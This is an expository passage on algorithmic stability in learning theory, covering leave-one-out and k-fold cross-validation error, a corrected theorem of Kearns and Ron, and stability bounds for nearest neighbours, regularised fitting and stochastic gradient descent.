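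Kearns and Ron introduced error stability, which requires only that the risk change by less than β₂, except with probability β₁. They used it to prove "sanity-check" bounds, which show that, in the worst case, the leave-one-out estimate is not much worse than the training error. Their main example is an algorithm that minimises training error over a class of VC dimension d.

For such an algorithm, the leave-one-out error is never below the training error. Suppose the full rule gets example i wrong but the rule fitted without it gets it right. The second rule minimises training error on the other n − 1 examples, so it makes no more mistakes on them than the full rule does. It would then make fewer mistakes on the whole sample, which is impossible because the full rule minimises training error on that sample.

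Vapnik proved that, with high probability, every rule in the class has a training error within roughly √(d/n) of its risk, up to a logarithmic factor. The leave-one-out error is therefore rarely far below the risk. The theorem also implies error stability, because the rules fitted with and without one example must both be nearly as good as the best in the class. The leave-one-out error is therefore close to the risk on average, and since it is rarely far below the risk, it can't often be far above it.

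The resulting bound on the difference is

8√((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2)/n)/δ.

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 6.1, which is too large to be useful because an error rate can't be off by more than 1. Vapnik's bound for the training error is 0.07 in the same case. Leave-one-out is therefore "not much worse" only in how its error bound depends on d and n. Kearns and Ron say they were interested in this qualitative behaviour, not in the constants.

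They extend the result to randomised algorithms that favour rules with fewer training errors. For gradient descent they offer only a plausible argument: each example pulls the model towards fitting it, so removing the example should make the model worse at predicting it. This is strictly true only for a single step.

Error stability alone isn't enough to make the leave-one-out error accurate. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 0 to 11 on a clock face, all equally likely, and the correct label is always "no". The algorithm adds up the inputs in its sample to get a total t, then labels x "yes" if t + x, counted around the clock, falls between 0 and 5. Every such rule is wrong on half the inputs, so the risk is 50% whatever the sample. When we leave out an input x and test the resulting rule on it, t + x is the total of the whole sample, whichever input we left out. So either all the tests fail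 or none do, and the leave-one-out error is always 0% or 100%.

### An error in the theory

Kearns and Ron also claimed the converse, that leave-one-out can't be accurate without error stability. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, report that this theorem is wrong. They explain the mistake in an appendix to *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2026). In their proof, Kearns and Ron start from the fact that, with some probability, adding the last example lowers the risk by at least β₂, and conclude that the average risk must fall too. But the risk may rise on other samples, which can cancel the decrease.

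The counterexample has inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label "yes" above ½. Given all n examples, the algorithm computes the fraction p labelled "yes" and returns a rule whose risk is exactly p. Given fewer examples, it always predicts "no". The leave-one-out tests therefore fail on exactly the "yes" examples, so the leave-one-out error is also p and equals the risk on every sample. Yet removing one example changes the risk from p to ½, a change of ¼ on average when n = 2.

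No one would use this algorithm, but it disproves the theorem. The intuition that an accurate leave-one-out error requires stability is still a good guide to ordinary algorithms, and a weaker version of the theorem is true.

### Two sources of error

That version comes from a formula in the 2025 paper, which covers k-fold cross-validation with equal folds, including leave-one-out. Let R̄ be the average risk of the k models, each fitted without one fold, and let C₁ and C₂ be the average losses on two of the folds. The mean squared error is

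E[(R̄ − R)²] + ((k − 1)/k) × Cov(C₁, C₂) + v/n + a correction.

The first term, which Nachum and colleagues call squared loss stability, measures how much the risk changes when one fold is left out of a model's training data. The covariance measures how much the errors on different folds rise and fall together. The quantity v is the average variance of the loss on a new example, so v/n is the ordinary noise from n tests. The correction is small if the risk varies little from one training sample to the next.

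The covariance can be negative, but never below −1/(2n) when the loss lies between 0 and 1, so it can offset the first term only slightly. Therefore, if the risk varies little between samples, cross-validation can be accurate only if removing a fold also changes the risk little. This conclusion does not apply to the counterexample, because the risk of its full rule varies widely between samples.

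For the majority rule on coin flips, the risk is always ½, so the first term and the correction are zero. Apart from the ordinary noise, all the error comes from covariance. Suppose that one fold has extra heads, another has extra tails, and the rest of the sample is evenly balanced. The rule tested on the second fold is trained on the first, so it predicts heads, and the rule tested on the first fold is trained on the second, so it predicts tails. Both test errors are then above ½. If both folds have extra heads, both test errors are below ½.

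The 2025 paper shows that this covariance is of order √k/n, which makes cross-validation less accurate as the number of folds grows. Three folds are enough to give a mean squared error of order 1/n, the same order as that of a test on n fresh examples.

The 2026 paper works out the constants. For 6,000 coin flips, its formulas give:

| Number of folds | Mean squared error relative to 6,000 fresh examples | Equivalent number of fresh examples |
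|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3,700 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3,500 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 1,100 |
| 6,000 (leave-one-out) | 63 | 96 |

Three folds give the smallest covariance, but two give the smallest mean squared error. This is because the formula multiplies the covariance by (k − 1)/k, which is ½ for two folds and ⅔ for three. In large samples, the ratio for two folds is 1 + 2/π, or about 1.64.

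These results also give a lower bound for every algorithm that minimises training error over a class with at least two different rules. If every example has the same input, on which two of the rules disagree, and a coin flip between their predictions decides each label, the algorithm must behave like the majority rule except in how it breaks ties. So for each such algorithm there is a distribution on which k-fold cross-validation has a mean squared error of at least order √k/n.

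In 2025 Nachum and colleagues concluded that no training-error minimiser can match the 1/n rate of a fresh test set. The 2026 paper limits this conclusion to cases where the number of folds, k, grows with n, because √k/n is of order 1/n when k is fixed. For fixed k, the remaining gap is a constant factor, which is at least 1.64 on the coin-flip distribution.

Earlier theory pointed the other way. Removing a larger fold is more likely to reverse the majority rule's prediction, so bounds based on hypothesis stability get worse as the number of folds falls. Kumar, Lokshtanov and colleagues (2013), in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Cross-Validation via Loss Stability*, had a sharper bound. They compared the cross-validation error with the average risk of the k models and showed that the variance of the difference is at most

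(1/k) × (the variance for a single fold) + (1 − 1/k) × γ,

where γ is the average squared change in the loss, measured relative to the model's risk, when a fresh example replaces one training example. With 6,000 coin flips and two folds, this bound is about 0.0037 and the true value is 0.00007. The bound ignores how rarely a single replacement matters to both folds at once. It does much better for regression with squared-error loss, where Kumar and colleagues found that k folds reduce the variance to at most 3/k of its value for one fold.

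### When more folds help, and when they hardly matter

Nachum and colleagues also give an example in which using few folds works very badly. The algorithm must find d unknown coefficients, and each example supplies one linear equation, in arithmetic where numbers wrap around at a prime q. If several solutions fit, it picks one at random. A wrong solution gives the right answer on only 1/q of inputs, which is no better than guessing.

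Suppose d = 50, q = 101 and there are 60 examples. The full sample almost certainly determines all the coefficients, so the risk is zero. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 48 examples, too few to determine 50 coefficients, and gives an error of about 99%. Ten-fold trains on 54 and leave-one-out on 59, which are nearly always enough. The first term of the formula dominates here because removing a large fold raises the risk from 0% to 99%.

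For some algorithms, using more folds reduces the error by at most a constant factor compared with testing on a single fold. The 2025 example counts the "yes" labels, divides by the square root of the fold size, rounds down, and predicts "no" if the result is even and "yes" if it is odd. When the labels are coin flips, the covariance between two folds is about 0.042 divided by the fold size, however large the rest of the sample is. The variance for a single fold is 0.25 divided by the fold size, so averaging over any number of folds reduces it at most about sixfold. Kumar and colleagues built a similar rule in 2013 to show that a perfectly stable risk does not guarantee a large benefit from averaging.

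### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval requires the distribution of the error as well as its average size. The simplest interval treats the n held-out losses as if they were independent. If C is now the k-fold error and s is the standard deviation of these losses, the 95% interval is

C ± 1.96 s/√n.

With 1,000 yes/no examples and an error of 20%, it runs from 17.5% to 22.5%.

Lei proves that this interval is valid in large samples for any number of folds, including leave-one-out, if the algorithm is stable enough and no small group of test examples dominates the variance. The algorithm is stable enough if replacing one training example changes the loss on a new example by much less than σ/√n in root mean square, where σ is the standard deviation, across test examples, of the loss averaged over training samples. The proof simplifies earlier work by Bayle and colleagues and by Austern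 and Zhou.

The Efron–Stein inequality shows why the factor √n appears. If the root mean square change is c, the training sample adds at most nc²/2 to the variance of the loss. This amount is negligible compared with σ² when c is much smaller than σ/√n. Each held-out loss then depends almost entirely on its own test example, and the test examples are independent.

The majority rule doesn't satisfy this condition. Replacing one example reverses the rule's prediction with probability of order 1/√n, so the root mean square change is of order n^(−1/4), which is far too large. With 100 coin flips, the leave-one-out interval contains the true risk in only 86% of samples. When the flips split evenly, every held-out loss is 1, so s is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%.

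As n grows, ties become rare and the coverage approaches 95%. But the leave-one-out error never exceeds 50% except when there are ties, so its distribution is not approximately normal. The upper limit C + 1.645 s/√n, which should hold in 95% of samples, holds in only about 90%.

The interval is for the average risk of the k models fitted during cross-validation. The final model's risk is slightly different because it has more training data. For predicting the mean, the difference is usually negligible. With 1,000 normal observations of variance 20, ten-fold cross-validation overestimates the final model's risk by 0.002 on average, while the interval extends about 1.75 in each direction. The difference can matter for an algorithm that is still improving quickly as it gets more data.

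Another target is the algorithm's average risk over all training samples of that size. An interval for it must also allow for some samples producing better models than others. Lei shows that the same interval works if replacing one example changes the risk by much less than σ/n. This is stricter than the condition on the loss, but the risk is often more stable than the loss. Near the best possible prediction, small changes to the prediction raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others, and these effects mostly cancel in the average. If the algorithm predicts normal data with the sample mean, replacing one example changes the loss by order 1/n but the risk by only order n^(−3/2).

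If the condition fails, the interval needs a larger variance, which Lei doesn't know how to estimate from the same data alone. The proposed solution is to set aside about √n examples, substitute them into the sample one at a time, and measure how much the cross-validation error changes. This also requires that the effect of replacing one example depend very little on whether another has been replaced.

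### Choosing the number of folds

No number of folds is best for every algorithm. When predictions change smoothly with the data, more folds are usually slightly better. For the mean of 100 normal observations, the mean squared error of two-fold cross-validation is 13% higher than that of 100 fresh tests, while that of leave-one-out is 2% higher. Leave-one-out requires only one fit for least squares and ridge regression, so there is little reason to use fewer folds with them.

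Leave-one-out is riskier for a classifier that can switch between very different rules with nearly equal training errors. On coin flips, using ten folds multiplies the mean squared error by about 2.4 at any large sample size, while leave-one-out multiplies it by a factor that grows like √n. Five or ten folds are therefore a reasonable default for such classifiers, except when the sample is barely large enough to learn from, as in the example with 50 coefficients. Removing even a tenth of such a sample can make the model useless.

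These recommendations are for estimating the risk of one algorithm chosen in advance. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, cite an experiment with random labels in which the best of 100,000 classifiers had an average leave-one-out error of 16.8%, although its true error was 50%. Changing the number of folds doesn't remove this kind of selection bias. Cory-Wright and Gómez prove an upper limit on the risk that holds for all N candidates at once. For losses between 0 and 1, it adds to the cross-validation error a term for instability and a further

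√(k ln(2kN/δ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 examples, ten folds, 100,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, this last term alone is 0.30. For leave-one-out, the term is always greater than 1, so the limit is uninformative.

Lei explains that when leave-one-out or ordinary k-fold cross-validation is used to choose a model, it can keep selecting a linear regression with unnecessary variables, however large the sample. The extra variables increase the risk so little that the noise in the tests hides the difference. To find the correct model reliably, cross-validation must train on a fraction of the data that shrinks as the sample grows and test on the rest, whereas leave-one-out trains on all but one example.

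## From insensitivity to one example to a bound on generalisation

The leave-one-out error estimates the risk accurately when the algorithm is stable. Stability also limits how far the training error can fall below the risk, and calculating the training error takes no refitting.

### Swapping a training example for a fresh one

Let zᵢ be one of the examples in a sample S, and let z′ be a fresh draw from the same distribution. Write S′ for the sample with z′ in place of zᵢ. Since zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from one distribution, exchanging their roles leaves every expectation the same:

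E[ℓ(S, zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(S′, z′)].

On both sides, the test point belongs to the training sample. Averaging the left side over i gives the expected training error. The risk uses a test point from outside the sample, so its expectation is E[ℓ(S, z′)]. Subtracting gives

E[risk − training error] = the average over i of E[ℓ(S, z′) − ℓ(S′, z′)].

The expected generalisation gap therefore equals the expected drop in the loss at a point when that point replaces a training example. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove this for symmetric algorithms, for which all n terms are equal. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues prove it without assuming symmetry.

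For the mean of four observations with variance 20, this drop averages 25 − 15 = 10, the same as the gap found earlier.

If replacing one example never changes the loss at any point by more than γ, every term in the average is at most γ, and so is the expected gap. Suppose all observations lie between 0 and 12. For the mean of four observations, the worst case is a sample of four 12s in which a 0 replaces one of them. The squared error at 0 then falls from 144 to 81, so γ = 63. With a hundred observations γ is 2.87, while the expected gap is 0.4 if the variance is 20. The bound is loose, but like the gap it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations.

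Unlike bounds based on VC dimension, the proof does not depend on how many models the algorithm could have chosen. The identity therefore applies even to the k-nearest-neighbour rule, whose infinite VC dimension makes those bounds useless. Suppose the labels are coin flips, k is odd and the inputs are all distinct. A point that joins the training set becomes its own nearest neighbour, and its vote matters only if the other k − 1 votes are tied. The expected gap is half the probability of such a tie, which is 50 percentage points for k = 1, 13.7 for k = 9 and 4.0 for k = 101. For a given k, the gap is the same for any sample size and any number of input variables.

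### Five notions of stability

Uniform stability is often too much to ask. With a loss of 0 or 1, any change in the loss is a change of 1, so an algorithm with β below 1 must always return the same classifier. Weaker notions average over samples or test points:

- **Uniform stability:** |ℓ(S, z) − ℓ(S⁻ⁱ, z)| ≤ β for every sample S, every i and every test point z.
- **Hypothesis stability:** E|ℓ(S, z) − ℓ(S⁻ⁱ, z)| ≤ β₁, where z is a new example.
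- **Pointwise hypothesis stability:** E|ℓ(S, zᵢ) − ℓ(S⁻ⁱ, zᵢ)| ≤ β₂, where the test point is the removed example.
- **Error stability:** the risks of the models fitted to S and S⁻ⁱ differ by at most a constant.
- **On-average stability:** the average over i of E[ℓ(S, z′) − ℓ(S′, z′)] is close to zero. Positive and negative changes can cancel.

| Notion | What it controls | What it implies | An algorithm that has it but lacks another |
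|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The gap, both on average and with high probability | All the others | None |
| Hypothesis | The distance from leave-one-out error to risk | Error stability, on average over samples | Nearest neighbour lacks pointwise |
| Pointwise hypothesis | The distance from training error to leave-one-out error | On-average, if hypothesis stability also holds | The alternating rule (below) lacks on-average |
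| Error | How much the risk varies | None of the others | The clock-face rule lacks hypothesis |
| On-average | The expected gap, exactly | None of the others | The parity rule (below) lacks pointwise |

Removing one training example rarely changes the nearest-neighbour rule's prediction at a new input, but if the labels are coin flips, the loss at the removed example goes from 0 to 1 half the time. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (Kutin and Niyogi, 2002) gives a starker example, a rule that returns the recorded label at each training input and predicts "yes" everywhere else. If inputs never repeat and 30% of labels are "no", its risk is always 30% and its training error is always zero. Perfect error stability therefore does not bound the gap between risk and training error.

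The clock-face rule, which labels half the hours "yes" according to the total of its inputs, also has a constant risk of 50%. On average, removing an example changes its predictions on half of all inputs, so it lacks hypothesis stability.

The parity rule of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues predicts the next digit in a series of 0s and 1s. If the proportion of 1s is clearly above or below one half, it predicts the more common digit. Otherwise it uses parity, predicting 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. With 10,000 digits, it uses parity when the proportion of 1s is between 49.2% and 50.8%, which happens in about 90% of samples from a fair coin. In those samples, removing any 1 reverses the prediction. The loss at the removed digit rises about as often as it falls, so the average signed change is close to zero although the typical change is large.

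Under hypothesis stability, the expected leave-one-out error is within β₁ of the expected risk. Under pointwise stability, the expected training error is within β₂ of the expected leave-one-out error. The expected gap between training error and risk is therefore at most β₁ + β₂ when both conditions hold.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's statement that hypothesis stability implies error stability needs a qualification, because hypothesis stability is an average over samples, while their error stability must hold for every sample. For example, the majority rule on 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has excellent hypothesis stability, because a sample split 50/50 is extremely rare. But in such a sample, removing one flip can move the risk from 10% to 90%.

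### Removal and replacement

For uniform stability, the choice between removal and replacement matters little, since a removal constant of β gives a replacement constant of at most 2β. It matters more for the averaged notions, where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that, in general, neither removal stability nor replacement stability implies the other.

The alternating rule shows that pointwise stability does not guarantee generalisation. Suppose the correct label is always "no" and inputs never repeat. Given an even number of examples, the rule predicts "no" at its training inputs and "yes" everywhere else. Given an odd number, it does the reverse. Removing an example turns its input from a training input into a new one, but it also changes the parity, so the prediction at that input stays the same. Pointwise stability is therefore perfect at every sample size, but with an even number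 of examples the training error is zero and the risk is 100%.

A published theorem of Bousquet and Elisseeff bounds the gap between risk and training error using pointwise stability alone, but the alternating rule violates this bound. Their proof uses pointwise stability to compare the loss at example i after training without that example and after training with a new example in its place. Neither training sample contains example i, so this step needs hypothesis stability.

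Terminology also differs between papers. Bousquet and Elisseeff define uniform stability by removing a training example, whereas Kutin and Niyogi credit them with a definition by replacement, so β can differ by a factor of two. Kutin and Niyogi's "weak hypothesis stability" limits the largest change over all test points, a much stronger condition than the limit on average change that most other papers call hypothesis stability. Recent work often uses replacement throughout. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) do so in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* and note that, for penalised training-error minimisers, converting from removal changes only the constant. This is correct for uniform stability but not for the pointwise version.

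### Is stability necessary?

On-average stability equals the expected gap, so an algorithm without it can't have a small expected gap. It is harder to say whether an algorithm needs stability to find a good model. An algorithm is consistent if its expected risk approaches the lowest risk in the class, R*, as the sample grows.

For empirical risk minimisation, one direction is short. The chosen model's training error is no higher than that of the best model in the class, whose training error averages R*. Hence

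E[risk] − R* ≤ E[risk − training error],

and the right-hand side is the quantity in the swap identity. A stable minimiser is therefore consistent.

In *Statistical Learning*, a 2002 memo that became a journal article in 2006, Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues proved that a form of leave-one-out stability is necessary and sufficient for empirical risk minimisation to be consistent. Their condition concerns the change in loss at the removed example. In *On Stability and Concentration of Measure* (2004), Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio showed that the signed average of this change is enough.

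Removing an example from a minimiser's training set never lowers the loss at that example, so the sign of the change makes no difference and the cancellation in the parity rule can't occur. For the same reason, a minimiser's leave-one-out error is never below its training error. For losses between 0 and 1, a calculation by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues implies that the pointwise stability of a minimiser at size n differs from its expected gap at size n − 1 by at most 1/n.

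How quickly stability improves depends on the distribution. The majority rule is unstable only near a tie. With a fair coin, going from 100 flips to 1,000 lowers the probability of an exact tie only from 0.08 to 0.025. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the probability falls from 0.01 to about 3 in 100 billion. Kutin and Niyogi proved that stability improves exponentially for any finite class with a single best model, and conjectured that it improves much more slowly when several models tie for best. *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Rubinstein and Simma, 2010) studies the transition between these two rates.

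Stability is necessary for an empirical risk minimiser to be consistent only if consistency is required under every distribution. Suppose a model is a finite set of points, its loss is 1 whenever a new point falls outside the set, and the points come from a continuous distribution. Every model then has risk 1, so every algorithm is consistent. But an empirical risk minimiser returns a set containing the training sample, so its training error is 0 and the gap between training error and risk is 1.

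The original argument for necessity relied on uniform convergence, which means that for large samples the training error is close to the risk for all models in the class at once. In classification, a class is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved necessity without it. Suppose some algorithm is consistent under every distribution, and run it on 10 examples drawn at random from a sample of 10,000. Those 10 are draws from the true distribution, so the resulting model's risk is close to R*, up to the error expected with 10 examples. They are also draws from the sample of 10,000, so the model's error on that sample is close to the smallest possible. Since nearly all of the sample is new to the model, its error there is also close to its risk. The smallest training error must therefore approach R* as both sample sizes grow. If a minimiser's risk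 also approaches R*, the gap between its training error and its risk shrinks to zero.

### Learning where uniform convergence fails

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found learnable problems outside classification for which uniform convergence fails. The main one is to find the centre of a distribution in a space with a huge number of coordinates. Each example is a point with a random half of its coordinates hidden. The loss of a proposed centre is its distance from that point, measured only in the visible coordinates. Proposed centres must lie within 1 of the origin.

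Suppose every point is at the origin. The best proposal is then the origin, with zero risk. With ten examples, a given coordinate is hidden in all of them with probability 1/1,024, so about ten coordinates out of 10,000 are never visible. A proposal at distance 1 from the origin along one of these coordinates has zero training error, but its risk is ½ because a new example shows that coordinate half the time. With infinitely many coordinates, such a proposal exists at every sample size, so uniform convergence fails.

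Minimising the training error is then unreliable, since the good and bad proposals tie. A small term added to the loss to favour proposals away from the origin can make the example worse. The minimiser is then unique and has a risk of at least ½, however large the sample, while the origin has a risk of 0.01.

Adding a penalty on the squared distance from the origin fixes this. Moving along an unseen coordinate now increases the penalty without reducing the training error, so the minimiser stays at zero on that coordinate. The penalty makes the algorithm stable, and it can shrink as the sample grows so that it distorts the answer less. The class still contains the bad proposals, with training errors far below their risks, but the algorithm no longer selects them.

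Restricting proposals to a smaller ball doesn't work. If all the points are at the origin, the radius must shrink to zero, but if they are all at distance 1 along the first coordinate, the radius must stay at 1. So the usual explanation of a penalty, that it confines the algorithm to a simpler class, doesn't apply here.

Their general theorem covers any problem with a bounded loss. Such a problem is learnable if and only if some algorithm is stable and has a training error that approaches the minimum. An algorithm is stable in this sense if, at any test point, replacing one of the n training examples changes the loss only slightly, on average over the choice of example.

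Any consistent algorithm can be made stable by running it on only √n of the n examples. With 10,000 examples, the new algorithm uses 100, so 99% of replacements have no effect. For losses between 0 and 1, the average change in loss is therefore at most 0.01. The new algorithm is still consistent, but it learns as slowly as if it had only 100 examples. The construction proves that a stable algorithm exists, but it isn't a practical method because it discards 99% of the data.

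The theorem also doesn't imply that every successful algorithm is stable. Suppose the earlier loss is reversed, so that a model is a finite set of points and its loss is 1 when a new point is in the set. An algorithm that returns its own sample, or the empty set if the sample contains a repeated point, is consistent under every distribution. When the distribution is continuous, its training error is 1 and its risk is 0, so it is as unstable as possible.

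### The constant predictor

A rule that ignores its data is perfectly stable but usually useless. For example, always predicting 0 gives γ = 0 and an expected gap of zero. But for observations with mean 7 and variance 20, its risk is 69, while the mean of four observations has an average risk of 25.

The objection is right that stability alone doesn't make an algorithm good. Stability bounds the gap, and the risk is the gap plus the training error. Kutin and Niyogi make the same point and add that the training error is easier to check because we can calculate it from the sample. The constant predictor fails that check because its training error also averages 69.

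Multiplying the sample mean by a number between 0 and 1 gives a range of predictors between the two:

| Prediction from four observations | Average training error | Average gap | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 69 | 0 | 69 |
| Half the sample mean | 28.5 | 5 | 33.5 |
| 0.9 times the sample mean | 15.5 | 9 | 24.5 |
| The sample mean | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The most stable rule has the highest risk. The rule with the lowest training error doesn't quite have the lowest risk, because a little shrinkage reduces the gap between training error and risk by more than it raises the training error.

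For an algorithm that doesn't exactly minimise the training error, the earlier inequality gains a term:

E[risk] − R* ≤ expected gap + E[training error − smallest possible training error].

Stability controls the first term and a good fit controls the second. Even when both are small, R* may be high because the class contains no good model. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make this point about uniform convergence in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Uniform convergence can rule out overfitting (risk far above the training error) but not underfitting (high training error). The same is true of stability. Whether a stable algorithm can also fit well depends on whether its inductive bias suits the problem.

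Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a learning method that minimises the sum of two terms, the worst-case excess training error and the worst-case effect of replacing an example. It searches over all symmetric functions from samples to models, including randomised ones. Minimising only the first term gives empirical risk minimisation, and minimising only the second gives a constant predictor. The method can learn every learnable problem with a bounded loss, but the search is far too large to carry out.

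## Which learning algorithms are stable

To apply these results to a real algorithm, we have to prove a bound on how much one example can change its output. No single method works for every algorithm, but a few short arguments cover many common ones.

### Nearest neighbours

Removing an example changes a k-nearest-neighbour prediction with probability at most k/n, so with a loss of 0 or 1 the rule's hypothesis stability is at most k/n. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005) prove this for k = 1 in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*. Each training example is the nearest neighbour for one region of inputs. The n regions cover every input, so their probabilities add up to 1, and because the examples all come from one distribution, each region has an expected probability of 1/n. For larger k, each new point has k neighbours among the n examples, so a given example is one of them with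 probability k/n.

This bound rises with k, although one example should matter less in a larger vote. Bousquet and Elisseeff quote a sharper bound from Devroye and Wagner, (4/n)√(k/2π). It grows more slowly with k because removing a neighbour matters only when the vote is almost tied, and such votes become rarer as k grows. For k = 101 and n = 10,000, the sharper bound is 0.0016, compared with 0.0101 for the first.

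Both bounds are averages. At any sample size, some samples have a nearly tied vote at some point, where removing one example reverses the prediction, so the uniform stability constant is 1. If the rule instead outputs the fraction of "yes" votes, removing one example changes that fraction by at most 1/k, which shrinks only if k grows with the sample.

### Fitting with a penalty

Suppose an algorithm chooses parameters w to minimise

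G_S(w) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(w, zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ℓ(w, z) is the loss of the model with parameters w on example z, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The proof needs two assumptions about the loss. It must be convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It must also change by at most L when the parameters move a distance of 1.

The penalty makes the objective strongly convex with constant λ, so it rises at least as fast as a parabola on every side of its minimum. Let w minimise the objective for S, let w′ minimise it for a sample S′ with z′ in place of z, and let D be the distance between w and w′. Then

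G_S(w′) − G_S(w) ≥ (λ/2)D²,

G_S′(w) − G_S′(w′) ≥ (λ/2)D².

When we add these inequalities, the penalties and the losses on the n − 1 shared examples cancel, leaving

(1/n)[ℓ(w′, z) − ℓ(w, z)] + (1/n)[ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w′, z′)] ≥ λD².

Each bracket is at most LD, so λD² ≤ 2LD/n. Dividing by λD gives

D ≤ 2L/(λn),

and since the loss changes by at most L times this distance,

γ ≤ 2L²/(λn).

With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, replacing one example changes the loss at any point by at most 0.002. Removing an example instead leaves only one bracket, which halves the bound, provided we still divide the remaining losses by n.

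Some losses are strongly convex without a penalty. Squared error is one when the prediction is a single constant, and its strong convexity constant is 2. If all observations lie between 0 and 12, L is 24, and the bound for a hundred observations is 5.76. This is about twice the exact value of 2.87 found earlier.

### Support vector machines and ridge regression

A support vector machine gives each input a score and predicts "yes" if the score is positive. It usually trains with the hinge loss, which is zero when the score is at least 1 on the correct side and otherwise grows by 1 for each unit the score falls short. Rosasco and Poggio, in *Stability of Tikhonov Regularization*, note that this loss never changes faster than the score. If the score is a weighted sum of inputs and every input vector has length at most κ, then L = κ and γ is at most 2κ²/(λn). The same holds when a kernel, a function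 that measures how similar two inputs are, replaces the ordinary inner product. For the Gaussian kernel, κ is 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff's proof omits the constant that many support vector machines add to the score.

This result applies to the score, but the predicted label can still flip when the score is near zero. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use a loss that is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and falls linearly in between. This loss changes by no more than the score does. It is also never smaller than the loss that counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so an upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the error rate.

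Ridge regression needs more care because the slope of the squared error grows with the error. Suppose the labels lie between 0 and B. If the predictions do too, then L = 2Bκ and γ ≤ 8B²κ²/(λn), which is 0.008 for B = κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000. Bousquet and Elisseeff's constant for ridge regression relies on the predictions staying in this range, but the penalty alone doesn't guarantee that. Setting all the weights to zero gives an objective of at most B², so the fitted weights satisfy (λ/2)‖w‖² ≤ B². In the example, predictions could then be as large as 4.5 and γ as high as 0.24. If the inputs or labels have no known upper limit, this argument gives no bound.

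### The trade-off between fit and stability

Doubling λ halves the bound on γ, but it also makes the model fit the training data less closely. According to Elisseeff and colleagues, a small λ lets the model fit the training data almost perfectly but makes the stability bound uninformative, while a large λ gives a tight bound but a worse fit.

We can put both effects in one formula. Let w* be any fixed model. The fitted model's objective is no higher than that of w*, and its expected generalisation gap is at most γ, so

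E[risk] ≤ risk of w* + (λ/2)‖w*‖² + 2L²/(λn).

For L = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1 and n = 10,000, the last two terms are:

| λ | Cost of the penalty | Cost of instability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.5002 |

The sum of the two terms is smallest when they are equal, at λ = 2L/(‖w*‖√n), where it equals 2L‖w*‖/√n. Both terms are upper bounds, so the best λ for a particular data set may be quite different, and people usually choose it by cross-validation.

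A loss that is already strongly convex needs no penalty, which avoids the first drawback. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) cites a 2009 result that, for such losses, the expected risk exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times L²/(λn). The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* shows that a squared penalty also stabilises fitting when a convex loss is smooth (its slope changes gradually), even if the slope has no upper limit.

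### Stochastic gradient descent

Many models are too large for their objective to be minimised exactly. Stochastic gradient descent starts from initial parameters and repeatedly picks a training example at random, then moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the loss on that example fastest. The distance moved is the step size α times the slope of the loss.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent on samples of size n that differ in one example. The runs start from the same point and make the same random choices, so at each step they use the same example with probability 1 − 1/n.

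Steps on shared examples don't push the runs apart if the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough. Suppose the model predicts a constant, the loss is squared error and α = 0.25. Each step then moves the prediction halfway to the observation. If the two runs are at 4 and 8 and both use the observation 6, they move to 5 and 7, so the distance halves. With α = 1, they move to 8 and 4, and the distance stays the same. Larger steps would increase it.

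For the general proof, let M be the most that the slope can change when the parameters move a distance of 1. If g and g′ are the slopes at w and w′, the squared distance after a shared step is

D² − 2α⟨w − w′, g − g′⟩ + α²‖g − g′‖²,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. For a smooth convex loss, that inner product is at least ‖g − g′‖²/M. The squared distance therefore can't increase if α ≤ 2/M.

With probability 1/n, the runs use different examples. Each then moves at most αL, so the distance grows by at most 2αL. Adding up the expected growth over T steps and multiplying by L gives

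γ ≤ (2L²/n) × (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

This bound holds for every pair of samples and every test point, on average over the algorithm's random choices. With L = 1, n = 10,000 and α = 0.01, it is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten passes.

The formula is the same as for penalised fitting, with the sum of the step sizes in place of 1/λ. Stopping early therefore lowers the bound, as a stronger penalty does, and likewise raises the training error. Averaging the parameters over all the steps roughly halves the bound. If the loss is strongly convex, shared steps bring the runs closer together, and Hardt and colleagues get a bound of 2L²/(λn) however long training lasts. This result requires step sizes of at most 1/M and parameters kept within a bounded region, since otherwise the slope would have no upper limit.

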